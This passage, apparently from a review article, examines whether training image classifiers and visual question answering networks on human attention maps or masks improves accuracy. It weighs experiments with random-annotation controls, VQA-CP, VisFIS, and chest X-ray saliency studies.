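The content of the maps evidently matters, but the shuffled maps produced half of the shift towards people and animals and about 40% of the shift towards small objects. The network also remained far from human behaviour, as the concentration of its attention moved only about a tenth of the way to human levels.

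Classification accuracy didn't improve. Knights used a Bayes factor to compare how probable the data were with and without a difference in accuracy. The data were 222 times as probable without a difference on ImageNet, 243 times on distorted ImageNet pictures, and 89 times on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

Knights presents this as human-like attention with no downside. But the training was designed to preserve the original network's representations, and it froze the layer that turns them into labels. If the rollout map becomes more human-like while the answers stay much the same, the map may have become more plausible without any change in the evidence the network uses. In Fel and colleagues' harmonized ViT, by contrast, the gradients changed a great deal and the rollout maps hardly at all, so training can evidently alter one kind of map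 without altering the other.

Knights argues that the network did not merely copy the surface pattern of human fixations, because the loss had no explicit term for animals or object size. He finds the network's shift from preferring large objects to preferring small ones especially hard to explain by copying. However, the human maps themselves favour animals and small objects, so a network that learned to reproduce them would show both preferences.

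The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. The model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and human fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights concludes that transformers are better suited to this training because their attention weights are separate from the rest of the network. But the optimisation itself failed, since the distance between the ResNet's maps and the human maps roughly doubled when the loss was supposed to reduce it. Fel and colleagues had also already improved both alignment and accuracy in a ResNet-50 with a different loss. The failure is therefore stronger evidence of a problem with this procedure than of a limitation of convolutional networks.

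## Do the gains come from what the annotations say, or from the extra training penalty?

When a network improves after training on human maps, the cause may be the added loss rather than the content of the maps. The loss changes how closely the network fits its training data, and on some tests that alone raises accuracy. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, one penalty helped almost as much with meaningless masks as with correct ones. Researchers have studied this possibility most in visual question answering, where papers published between 2019 and 2024 disagree about why similar training works.

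### A test set with different common answers

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What color are the bananas?", and chooses an answer from a long fixed list. The model can often guess the answer from the question alone. About 40% of training questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can do well on them by using the wording as a shortcut, without using the photograph.

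The VQA-CP dataset (CP stands for "changing priors") exposes this shortcut by redistributing the questions of an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to questions about sports might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing. "No" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in testing.

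Most of the experiments use a network called UpDn (short for "bottom-up top-down"). An object detector first finds a few dozen regions in the picture and describes each with a list of numbers. UpDn weights these regions by their relevance to the question, combines them with an encoding of the question, and scores every possible answer. Human maps therefore supervise boxes around objects rather than pixels. After ordinary training, UpDn gets about 63% on VQA v2 but only about 40% on VQA-CP.

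### HINT and SCR

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained UpDn to rank regions in the same order as people do. HINT stands for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning. It uses the VQA-HAT maps, which people made by sharpening blurred pictures, and these cover only about 6% of the training data. Each region $k$ gets a human score $s_k$ and a network score $\alpha_k$:

$$s_k=\frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k)+E_{\text{out}}(k)},\qquad \alpha_k=\sum_i\frac{\partial o_{\text{correct}}}{\partial P^k_i}$$

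$E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region's box. The network score adds up the gradients of the correct answer's score $o_{\text{correct}}$ with respect to the numbers $P^k_i$ that describe the region. The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. It finds the set $W$ of all pairs of regions $j$ and $k$ that the network ranks the wrong way round, and adds the differences between their scores to the ordinary loss:

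$$L=\lambda L_{\text{answer}}+\sum_{(j,k)\in W}|\alpha_j-\alpha_k|$$

Suppose the question is about the colour of a tern's bill, and people score the bill 0.9, the wing 0.6 and the lake 0.2. If the network scores them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all three pairs are in the wrong order and the ranking loss is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. The loss falls to 0 once the network ranks the bill above the wing and the wing above the lake.

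HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7% and on VQA v2 from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights did not help on VQA-CP (39.4%). To find out why, Selvaraju and colleagues hid regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. They concluded that supervising attention teaches a network to produce human-like attention without having to use it, whereas supervising gradients makes the network rely on the regions people marked.

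Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a network can be sensitive to the right region and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the region that most influenced this answer contained a banana. Their method, SCR, starts from a set $\mathcal I$ of regions that probably matter. It measures the sensitivity $S(a,v)$ of each answer $a$ to each region $v$ with gradients, much as HINT does, and uses two losses:

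$$L_{\text{infl}}=\min_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_{j\notin\mathcal I}\max\{0,\;S(a^*,v_j)-S(a^*,v_i)\}$$

$$L_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{a\in\mathcal B}w(a)\,\big[S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\big]$$

The first loss falls to zero when at least one region in the set influences the correct answer $a^*$ as much as every region outside it. This is looser than HINT's requirement because the order of the other regions doesn't matter. The second loss takes the most influential region in the set, $v^*$, and up to five wrong answers $\mathcal B$ that the network currently prefers to the correct one. It reduces that region's influence on these answers, so the banana should no longer support "hot dog". The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle".

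SCR raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.2% with the VQA-HAT maps, and to 49.5% when written human explanations determined the relevant objects. Wu and Mooney also tried a version without human explanations, in which they identified relevant objects from the words in the question and its answer, and it reached 48.5%.

They presented that version as a way to save annotators' work, but it also suggests that the human explanations contributed little. This evidence is inconclusive because the named objects are often the relevant ones. On average, they included a little over half of the objects in the human explanations.

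### The same gain from random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with annotations that should not help. This is the random-annotation control. One version inverted the human scores by subtracting them from 1, so that the lake in the example above becomes the most important region and the bill the least. Another gave every region a random score and kept it throughout training, and a third drew new random scores in every pass through the data. Each figure is an average of five runs:

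| Annotations | HINT, shifted test | HINT, training data | SCR, shifted test | SCR, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDn) | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1% | 71.9% | 49.2% | 69.6% |

Within each method, the results on the shifted test differ by at most 0.2 points, and none of these differences is statistically significant. The networks also get mostly the same questions right. HINT with human maps and HINT with random maps were both right or both wrong on 91 to 92% of the test questions. For HINT with human maps and ordinary UpDn, the figure was 84%.

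Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, which means changing training to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Here the network had learned to rely on how often each answer appeared in training. Any penalty that disturbs what it has learned will weaken its preference for the common answers, and this raises its score on VQA-CP because those answers are wrong more often in the test set.

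The results by question type fit this account. Ordinary UpDn answered 41.1% of yes/no questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing. HINT raised this to 65.2% with human maps and to about 67% with inverted or random ones. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, human maps raised accuracy by just 0.3 points, from 47.2% to 47.5%.

A network can score higher on a test just by forgetting how often each answer appeared in training. Suppose 70% of the yes/no answers in training are "no" and 70% of those in the test are "yes". A network that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test. One that has forgotten the training frequencies and guesses "yes" and "no" equally often scores 50%, although it has learned nothing about pictures.

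### A penalty with no maps

If forgetting is the cause, a penalty that uses no annotations should also work. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that pushes the scores of all answers, right and wrong, towards zero:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}\big(P,\,A_{\text{correct}}\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(P,\,\mathbf 0\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no targets. Here it treats each answer in the list as a separate target. $P$ holds the network's scores and $A_{\text{correct}}$ holds the correct ones. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave a score of 48.9% on the shifted test, better than HINT and about level with SCR.

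A simple calculation suggests how such a loss could help. Suppose a network sees only the question, and a proportion $t$ of the training examples have a certain answer. Ordinary training teaches it to give that answer a score of $t$, while the extra penalty lowers the best score to $t/(1+\lambda)$. If 70% of the answers are "no" and 30% are "yes", setting $\lambda=1$ lowers their scores from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.35 and 0.15. "No" still scores higher, but its lead in log-odds shrinks from 1.69 to 1.12. If evidence from the picture shifts the log-odds as much as before, it can now overturn the prior more often. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned for only a few passes, so their network may not have reached these values.

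They also treat the lower training accuracy as evidence against HINT and SCR, since a network that had learned to use the picture should do well on both the training and test sets. This argument is weaker than the random-map experiment. Guessing "tennis" raises accuracy on the training data, so a network that stopped guessing and started using the picture could also lose training accuracy.

### Differences hidden by equal totals

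The content of the annotations did have some effects in these experiments. With SCR, accuracy on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers was 48.0% with human explanations, 46.4% with inverted ones and 45.1% with random ones. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose in the same order, from 70.3% to 73.4% to 74.7%. Random annotations may have weakened the prior more but also damaged something useful, so that the two effects cancelled out in overall accuracy. This is only a possibility, because Shrestha and colleagues tested only overall accuracy for statistical significance.

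On VQA v2, where the answer frequencies don't change between training and test, HINT also reduced accuracy less with human maps (from 64.4% to 61.3%) than with fixed random ones (to 59.5%). SCR showed no such difference.

The clearest effect was on the saliency scores. Their rank correlation with human maps was 0.01 for ordinary UpDn, 0.05 after HINT with fixed random maps, and 0.10 after HINT with human maps. The human maps made the explanations slightly more plausible but did not improve accuracy on the shifted test. Even with human maps, the most influential region for 70% of HINT's correct answers was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

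The experiment therefore shows that gains on VQA-CP are not evidence that a network has learned from human maps. The content of the maps could still help a little, but a test where forgetting raises scores so much could hide that benefit.

### VisFIS and a gain that random maps don't reproduce

VisFIS, the method of Ying and colleagues, was the first of these methods to pass the random-annotation control. Its loss adds four terms to the ordinary one:

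$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_e),y\big)+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(U,f(x_u)\big)+\lambda_4L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_5\|\tilde e_u\|_1$$

The second term, sufficiency, is the cross-entropy loss for the correct answer $y$ on an input $x_e$ that keeps only the marked objects. The third, uncertainty, uses an input $x_u$ that keeps only the unmarked objects, and measures how far the network's answer probabilities are from the uniform distribution $U$. The researchers hide an object by replacing every number in its description with −1. Alignment rewards a high cosine similarity between the network's saliency scores and the human ones. The last term, invariance, penalises the saliency $\tilde e_u$ of unmarked objects.

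Unlike anything in HINT or SCR, the sufficiency and uncertainty terms depend on how the network answers when the input is changed, so it can't satisfy them just by producing better-looking gradients.

Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS on three datasets, splitting each so that the answer frequencies changed as in VQA-CP. They chose their settings on held-out questions with the training frequencies, so they didn't tune the method to the shift. For VQA-HAT they left out yes/no and number questions, which removes the questions on which forgetting had paid off most. The figures are accuracies of UpDn on the shifted questions:

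| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random objects, no annotations | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of artificial scenes with exact masks, VisFIS gained 7 points with real annotations and lost 3.5 with random ones. It also improved accuracy on questions with unchanged frequencies, from 71.4% to 72.8%. Forgetting the prior can't easily explain this second gain, since the prior is still useful for those questions.

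The 10.5-point gap between real and random annotations overstates the value of the real ones, because the random ones lowered accuracy. Ying and colleagues randomised the annotations for one term at a time on CLEVR-XAI. When they did so for sufficiency alone, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7%. This term then hides the same randomly chosen objects each time a question comes up, but still rewards the correct answer. When the hidden objects include the evidence, the network can answer correctly only by guessing or memorising, which probably strengthens its reliance on the question.

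Hiding a new random selection each time needs no annotations and raised accuracy to 39.1%. Compared with this fairer baseline, 4.7 points of VisFIS's gain appear to depend on the annotations. However, the baseline matches only one of VisFIS's four terms, so another penalty that needs no annotations might account for some of those points.

Each term also helped when added alone to ordinary training, with alignment raising accuracy on CLEVR-XAI to 41.6%, sufficiency to 40.9%, invariance to 38.9% and uncertainty to 38.3%. But when the other three terms used real annotations, accuracy was just as high with random annotations for invariance (44.2%). A method as a whole can therefore pass the control even if the annotations contribute nothing through one of its terms.

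Human judgement played a limited role in these results. Programs generated the relevant regions for CLEVR-XAI and GQA from the questions and scene descriptions. Of the three datasets, only VQA-HAT contains maps that people made by working on the images, and VisFIS did 1.9 points better there than hiding random objects. The largest gains came from annotations more precise than people's marks usually are.

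### Plausible, faithful and correct

Ying and colleagues also asked whether VisFIS works by making explanations more plausible. Across their UpDn models for CLEVR-XAI, the average plausibility of a model's explanations had little relation to its accuracy (a correlation of 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). Models trained with VisFIS were more accurate than ordinarily trained models, but their explanations were less plausible (a rank correlation with the annotations of 0.23, compared with 0.29).

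They found a relation between plausibility and correctness when they looked at individual predictions and took faithfulness into account. They scored the faithfulness of each explanation by keeping or removing the objects it ranked highest and measuring the change in the network's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the network's answer was correct about 90% of the time when plausibility was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility made essentially no difference.

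This makes sense, because a faithful explanation that points to the wrong object means the network used the wrong object, while an unfaithful one reveals little about what the network used. The result covers about 4 million predictions, but it is a correlation. Easy questions, for example, might have both correct answers and explanations that match the annotations.

Explanations that are both faithful and plausible might seem a good sign that a network will cope with a shift. Ying and colleagues tested this with three measures of being "right for the right reason": accuracy when the network is given only the marked objects, uncertainty when those objects are removed, and stability when unmarked objects change. VisFIS improved all three, raising accuracy with only the marked objects from 48.8% to 76.7%.

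These measures did not help predict which models would do well on shifted questions. Accuracy on unshifted questions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted ones. Combining it with the three measures gave 0.85, and combining it with plausibility and faithfulness gave 0.86. A network's average confidence raised the correlation to 0.91 for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI but didn't help for a second network. Ying and colleagues still consider the measures desirable in themselves but don't recommend them for predicting performance under a shift.

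### Relevant objects missing from the input

A network can't learn to use an object that its input doesn't contain. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector correctly supplied all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions in GQA. For the rest, it missed or wrongly described at least one.

The usual way of transferring annotations to the input makes this worse. It treats a detected object as relevant if its box overlaps the annotated one, however the detector describes its contents. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, the added loss trains the network to rely on the description of a horse when the answer is "cow". Matching by position alone marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the description also had to match.

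To correct this, Reich and Schultz replaced the detector's numerical descriptions with encoded words for each object's name and attributes, along with its position. They could then correct wrong descriptions and add missing objects in the training data. They left the test inputs as the detector produced them, but also reported results for test questions whose relevant objects were all present and correctly described. The next table gives UpDn's accuracy on shifted GQA questions. The figures for supervised training on corrected inputs use the stricter matching:

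| Supervision | Detector's inputs, all questions | Corrected inputs, all questions | Detector's inputs, complete questions | Corrected inputs, complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 45.4% | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Attention weights | 42.3% | 46.8% | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| HINT | 41.8% | 46.5% | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 42.9% | 46.6% | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 44.1% | 48.7% | 57.6% | 68.8% |

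Accuracy on the complete questions is 12.9 points higher with VisFIS on corrected inputs than with ordinary training on the detector's inputs. About half of this gain comes from the better inputs, since correcting the training inputs added 6.6 points without any explanation supervision. VisFIS then added another 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 on the detector's inputs.

HINT lowered accuracy slightly when the inputs were faulty but raised it by 1.6 points when they were correct. Supervising attention weights, which had failed in Selvaraju and colleagues' experiments, added 3.6 points with correct inputs. Reich and Schultz conclude that earlier tests underestimated these methods.

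They didn't run the corrected experiment with random annotations, so some of the 6.3 points could still come from regularisation. Their comparison of the two ways of matching is a partial substitute. With corrected inputs and position-only matching, VisFIS reached 66.4% on the complete questions, 2.4 points less than with the stricter matching. The other three methods also did better with stricter matching, though HINT and SCR improved by less than a point. More accurate annotations led to better results with the same inputs and the same kind of penalty, which suggests that their content matters. But the stricter method also replaced graded scores with all-or-nothing ones, which could explain some of the improvement.

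The benefit did not appear with the human maps in VQA-HAT. On the complete shifted questions, UpDn with corrected inputs scored 28.6% both with and without VisFIS, and the results varied by about two points between runs. The correction was harder to make there because the available object labels cover only 80 categories and the human maps highlight areas without showing which object in them is relevant.

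### Tests that a network can pass without the relevant object

The shifted tests are also a weak measure of whether a network uses the right part of the picture. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) proposed a direct check in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*. They ask the network the same question with all objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. The answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same when the irrelevant objects are removed and changes when the relevant ones are removed.

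On a shifted version of GQA, 19.3% of UpDn's answers were well grounded after ordinary training, 19.6% after HINT and 25.2% after VisFIS. This is further evidence that VisFIS changes what the network uses, but it isn't independent of the training, because VisFIS trains the network on nearly what the grounding measure tests. Its sufficiency term uses inputs with the irrelevant objects hidden, and its uncertainty term uses inputs with the relevant objects hidden.

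Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, applied the check to several shifted tests, including VQA-CP. UpDn answered 36% of the VQA-CP questions at least partly correctly without good grounding, and another 14% with it. A network can evidently do fairly well on this test without using the relevant objects, so a change in its score is poor evidence that it has changed which objects it uses.

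These percentages assume that the annotations are complete. Reich and colleagues describe a question about a footballer's shirt where the annotation marks only one player. When that player is removed, teammates in the same shirt remain in the picture, so a network could have a good reason to keep its answer and still fail the check.

The second 2024 paper also describes a stricter test. For a GQA question whose answer is an object, such as "cat", the test changes that object's description in the input to "dog", so the correct answer to the same question becomes "dog". UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% on the original inputs to 16.3% on the changed ones, and it gave correct answers without good grounding on only 3.7% of the changed inputs. Training on corrected inputs raised its accuracy on the changed inputs to 64.4% without any explanation supervision. A researcher who had added HINT and corrected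 the inputs at the same time could easily have credited the human maps with this improvement.

### What a sound control must include

The most important comparison is with a model trained using the same loss, inputs and number of annotated examples, but with annotations unrelated to the pictures. These annotations should otherwise resemble the real ones. Giving each picture another picture's map achieves this better than drawing random scores, because it preserves the size of the marked areas and any tendency for them to be near the centre.

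Meaningless annotations can do harm, as VisFIS's sufficiency term shows, so a study also needs a baseline with a good penalty that uses no annotations. Researchers should tune this baseline as carefully as their own method. Otherwise, they may credit the annotations with a gain that comes from better tuning.

Studies should report accuracy on training data and on unshifted questions alongside accuracy on shifted ones. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting both training and test accuracy. Results for each type of question also help, because the same overall accuracy can hide gains on some types and losses on others. At least one test should be hard to pass without using the relevant object, such as the test in which a cat becomes a dog.

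Some recent work uses meaningless annotations as a control. Knights's 2026 study of human fixations, for example, includes a network trained on maps shuffled between pictures. But one study of an image classifier is not enough to show that the practice has become routine. The question-answering experiments also give only limited guidance about current vision-language models.

Of the models in those experiments, LXMERT is the closest to the vision-language models of 2026. It is a transformer trained on pictures and text together before it learns to answer questions. VisFIS raised its accuracy on shifted CLEVR-XAI questions from 73.8% to 74.8% with real annotations, while random ones lowered it to 71.8%. With Reich and Schultz's corrected inputs, VisFIS gained 2.8 points on complete shifted questions, SCR gained almost nothing and HINT lost 2.2. LXMERT is far smaller than the 2026 models and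 receives a list of detected objects. A model that takes in the whole picture may respond differently to human maps, so it would need its own random-annotation control.

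## Does a classifier that looks in the right place generalise better?

Researchers who supervise explanations usually expect a classifier that relies on the right part of a picture to do better on unfamiliar pictures. The question-answering tests are a weak check on this, because a network can raise its score by no longer favouring common answers. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the expectation on chest X-rays. They trained networks with several kinds of mask supervision, then measured the networks' accuracy and where their saliency fell. They had assumed that accuracy and saliency would improve together, but on real X-rays they often didn't.

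### Three tasks with a reversed shortcut

In each task, a shortcut predicts the label during training and usually points to the wrong label in the test.

The simplest task uses artificial pictures that contain one or two crosses, which the masks mark. In the 500 training pictures, a small box sits in the bottom left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom right corner if there are two. The test pictures swap the corners, so a network that relies on the box gets every answer wrong.

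In the hospital task, the network must recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart come from PadChest, and in the test 90% come from the NIH. Earlier work had found that networks often highlight the patient's shoulder in mixed collections like this one. Viviano and colleagues therefore used the same mask for every picture, a large circle that excludes the edges.

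The last task is to recognise pneumonia in X-rays taken from two views, with the beam entering through either the chest or the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one view, and in the test 90% come from the other. The masks are boxes that experts drew around the signs of pneumonia. The researchers also made a version of each X-ray task without a shift, in which the disease was equally common in both hospitals or both views.

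### How the networks used the masks

GradMask is a gradient penalty much like that of Ross and colleagues, but it uses the difference between the two class scores before they become probabilities:

$$L_{\text{GradMask}}=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\left\|\frac{\partial|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\right\|_2$$

Here $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ are the scores, and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the relevant region. Unlike the penalty on log-probabilities, this penalty uses the scores, so it doesn't shrink as the network becomes undecided.

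ActDiff shows the network each picture twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled into a random order. It then penalises the distance between the network's internal representations $o$ of the two versions:

$$L_{\text{ActDiff}}=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\big\|_2$$

The adversarial variant has the same aim but replaces the distance with a second network, which is trained to predict from the representation whether the picture was intact or masked. The classifier is trained to make those predictions fail. The simplest method is to train only on masked pictures and test on intact ones. The researchers also included the original penalty of Ross and colleagues.

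They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive picture higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always scoring the negative picture higher gives 0.

To measure location, they took the $n$ highest-scoring pixels in a saliency map, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the mask, and calculated the IoU between those pixels and the mask. If a share $q$ of those pixels lies inside the mask, the IoU is $q/(2-q)$. They did this for input gradients, for occlusion, which hides parts of the picture, and for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients add up a pixel's gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiply the sum by the change in the pixel's value.

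### Accuracy and overlap come apart

On the crosses, networks with a higher IoU also had a higher AUC across all the training runs. The ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of about 0. Networks trained with ActDiff, the adversarial variant or masked pictures all learned to count crosses. Training with either of the two gradient penalties was less stable and never reached the best accuracy, but it did stop the network from relying on the box.

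The X-ray results were less orderly. The table gives averages over ten runs, with IoU measured by integrated gradients:

| Training | Hospital shift: AUC | Hospital shift: IoU | Hospital, no shift: AUC | View shift: AUC | View shift: IoU | View, no shift: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Masked pictures only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
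| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

In the hospital task, ActDiff raised the share of highlighted pixels inside the circle from about 50% to 73%, but AUC rose by only 0.03, less than the variation between runs. Training on masked pictures raised AUC more while changing the map much less.

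In the view task, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The share of highlighted pixels inside the boxes fell from about 10% to about 4%. If the boxes cover a tenth of the picture, highlighting pixels at random would give an IoU of about 0.05, so even the ordinary network's map located the pneumonia no better than chance.

Starting from 0.20 also makes a large gain easier. A network that stopped using the view and learned nothing about pneumonia would score 0.5, roughly what GradMask achieved. Only improvement beyond 0.5 is evidence that a network detected the disease.

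Without a shift, masks rarely helped. Of the ten results in the table, eight are worse than ordinary training, one is equal, and GradMask's result in the hospital task is 0.01 better. Some of the drops are small, but training on masked pictures cut AUC in the view task from 0.76 to 0.50. A network trained only on shuffled backgrounds may perform poorly on real ones, and the area around a small box probably contains useful evidence.

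### Did the masks cause the gain?

Besides the fall in IoU, there is another reason to doubt that ActDiff worked by directing the network to the boxes. Viviano and colleagues repeated their search for the best settings with a wider range of penalty weights. In the view task, the best weight they found was about $10^{-12}$, and the network reached an AUC of 0.71, slightly better than before. At that weight, the two representations would have to be about a trillion units apart to add 1 to the loss, so the penalty probably did almost nothing, although the researchers suggest that even tiny weights are powerful when the boxes are small.

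The ordinary network also had a much higher learning rate, about 0.01, than the two ActDiff networks, which had rates of 0.00004 and 0.00002. The experiment didn't include an ordinary network trained at a similarly low rate, so it can't separate the effect of the masks from the effect of the lower learning rate.

The choice of validation pictures also mattered. In the main experiment, these pictures had the same reversed shortcut as the test, and the researchers used them to choose the settings and which version of the network to keep from training. When they gave the validation pictures the training skew instead, ActDiff scored 0.33 in the view task and ordinary training scored 0.37. They kept the same learning rate and used a penalty weight of 1, close to the earlier 1.6, so much of the original gain may have come from keeping a version of the network that relied less on the view.

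The gains in the hospital task were more robust. With skewed validation pictures, GradMask scored 0.74 and training on masked pictures scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues recommend validating on pictures from a different environment than the training pictures, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

Whatever caused the ActDiff networks to improve, they recognised pneumonia better while their maps overlapped less with the boxes. Across the individual networks in the two shifted X-ray tasks, there was no clear relation between AUC and IoU. This agrees with the VisFIS experiments, in which plausible and faithful explanations didn't help to predict accuracy under a shift.

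### Individual errors at a new hospital

Saliency maps could still be useful if they showed which of a network's decisions were wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on a convolutional DenseNet and a vision transformer, both trained on NIH chest X-rays without mask supervision. They examined 303,768 decisions per network on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

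For each decision, they calculated "enrichment", the share of saliency on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of the image and has 90% of the saliency, enrichment is 1.5. They then measured how often a correct positive finding had higher enrichment than a false one, again using AUC, so 0.5 means enrichment does not distinguish the two.

For the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps, this figure was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence scored higher at all three, with 0.65 at the NIH and 0.69 in Hanoi. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence never improved it meaningfully, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse. Once confidence was taken into account, maps concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more errors at the NIH, so the detector had learned to treat such maps as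 a sign of error, but in Hanoi they went with fewer errors.

Much of that reversal reflects which diseases the network reported at each hospital. Within a single disease, the median figure was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so enrichment was almost uninformative at both hospitals. Keeping only the most confident half of the DenseNet's positive findings in Hanoi would reduce the share that were false from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment would reduce it only to 50%.

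Enrichment is a lenient standard because it counts any saliency on the chest, even on the wrong lung or on a shortcut within the chest. The result is strong evidence against using this check to catch errors, but weaker evidence about maps scored against the exact site of the disease. In a stricter comparison on Stanford images, the peak of the DenseNet's map fell inside the marked finding only 58% of the time, compared with 89% for the point radiologists chose.

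### Why a better location may not help

One possible reason is that the shortcut lies inside the mask. The direction of an X-ray changes how large the heart looks, so a network can learn something about the view from the chest itself. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues found a likely case in retinal photographs (*Mask of truth*, 2024). Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup relative to the optic disc, but disc size alone isn't a sign of the disease. The researchers trained a network on pictures that showed only the disc, then slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma pictures alone. AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0. The network had apparently learned to use size, yet a saliency map centred on the disc would still look correct.

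Researchers could check for shortcuts inside the mask by training a separate classifier to predict the hospital or the view from those pixels alone. If it succeeds, a network can rely only on pixels inside the mask and still use the shortcut.

A shortcut may also be spread across the whole image, such as a difference in contrast, noise or texture between scanners. ActDiff shuffles the background pixels but keeps their values, so the original and shuffled images have the same overall brightness, and the penalty does not discourage the classifier from using it.

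Sourget and colleagues' X-ray experiments suggest how widely such information can be spread. They trained networks on PadChest images with a rectangle around the lungs removed. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.72 and 0.60 for a model given only the patient's sex, birth year and the X-ray's view. A radiology resident who examined images without lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. Some of what the networks used may be real evidence outside the lungs that the resident missed. But the same networks scored only 0.58 for effusion and 0.52 for pneumonia on NIH images, as we would expect if most of what they used was specific to PadChest.

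Training networks on the lungs alone didn't solve the problem. They scored 0.53 for effusion on the NIH images, compared with 0.72 for networks trained on whole images. This comparison is somewhat biased against masking, because the test images were intact and the lungs-only networks had never seen anything outside the lungs. A fairer test would mask the NIH images too. To test whether a shortcut has no location, researchers could change the contrast or texture of whole images without altering the anatomy, and check whether the networks' answers change.

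Another possibility is that the network looks in the right place but the map is wrong. In Viviano and colleagues' artificial task, the network trained only on masked pictures could not have learned to use the box, and it generalised well, but its integrated gradients still highlighted the box. In the view task, the measured effect of this kind of training also differed between the three saliency methods. IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08 with integrated gradients but fell from 0.08 to 0.04 with occlusion.

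The remedy is to change the image and measure how the classifier responds. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) does this for a network trained on Waterbirds. With the background blanked out, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. With only the background visible, accuracy was over 90% on two of the four combinations and below 35% on the other two, as one would expect if the network guesses the bird from its surroundings. For X-rays, *RoentMod* (2025) uses an image generator to add or remove a feature, so researchers can test for shortcuts without blanking out part of the image.

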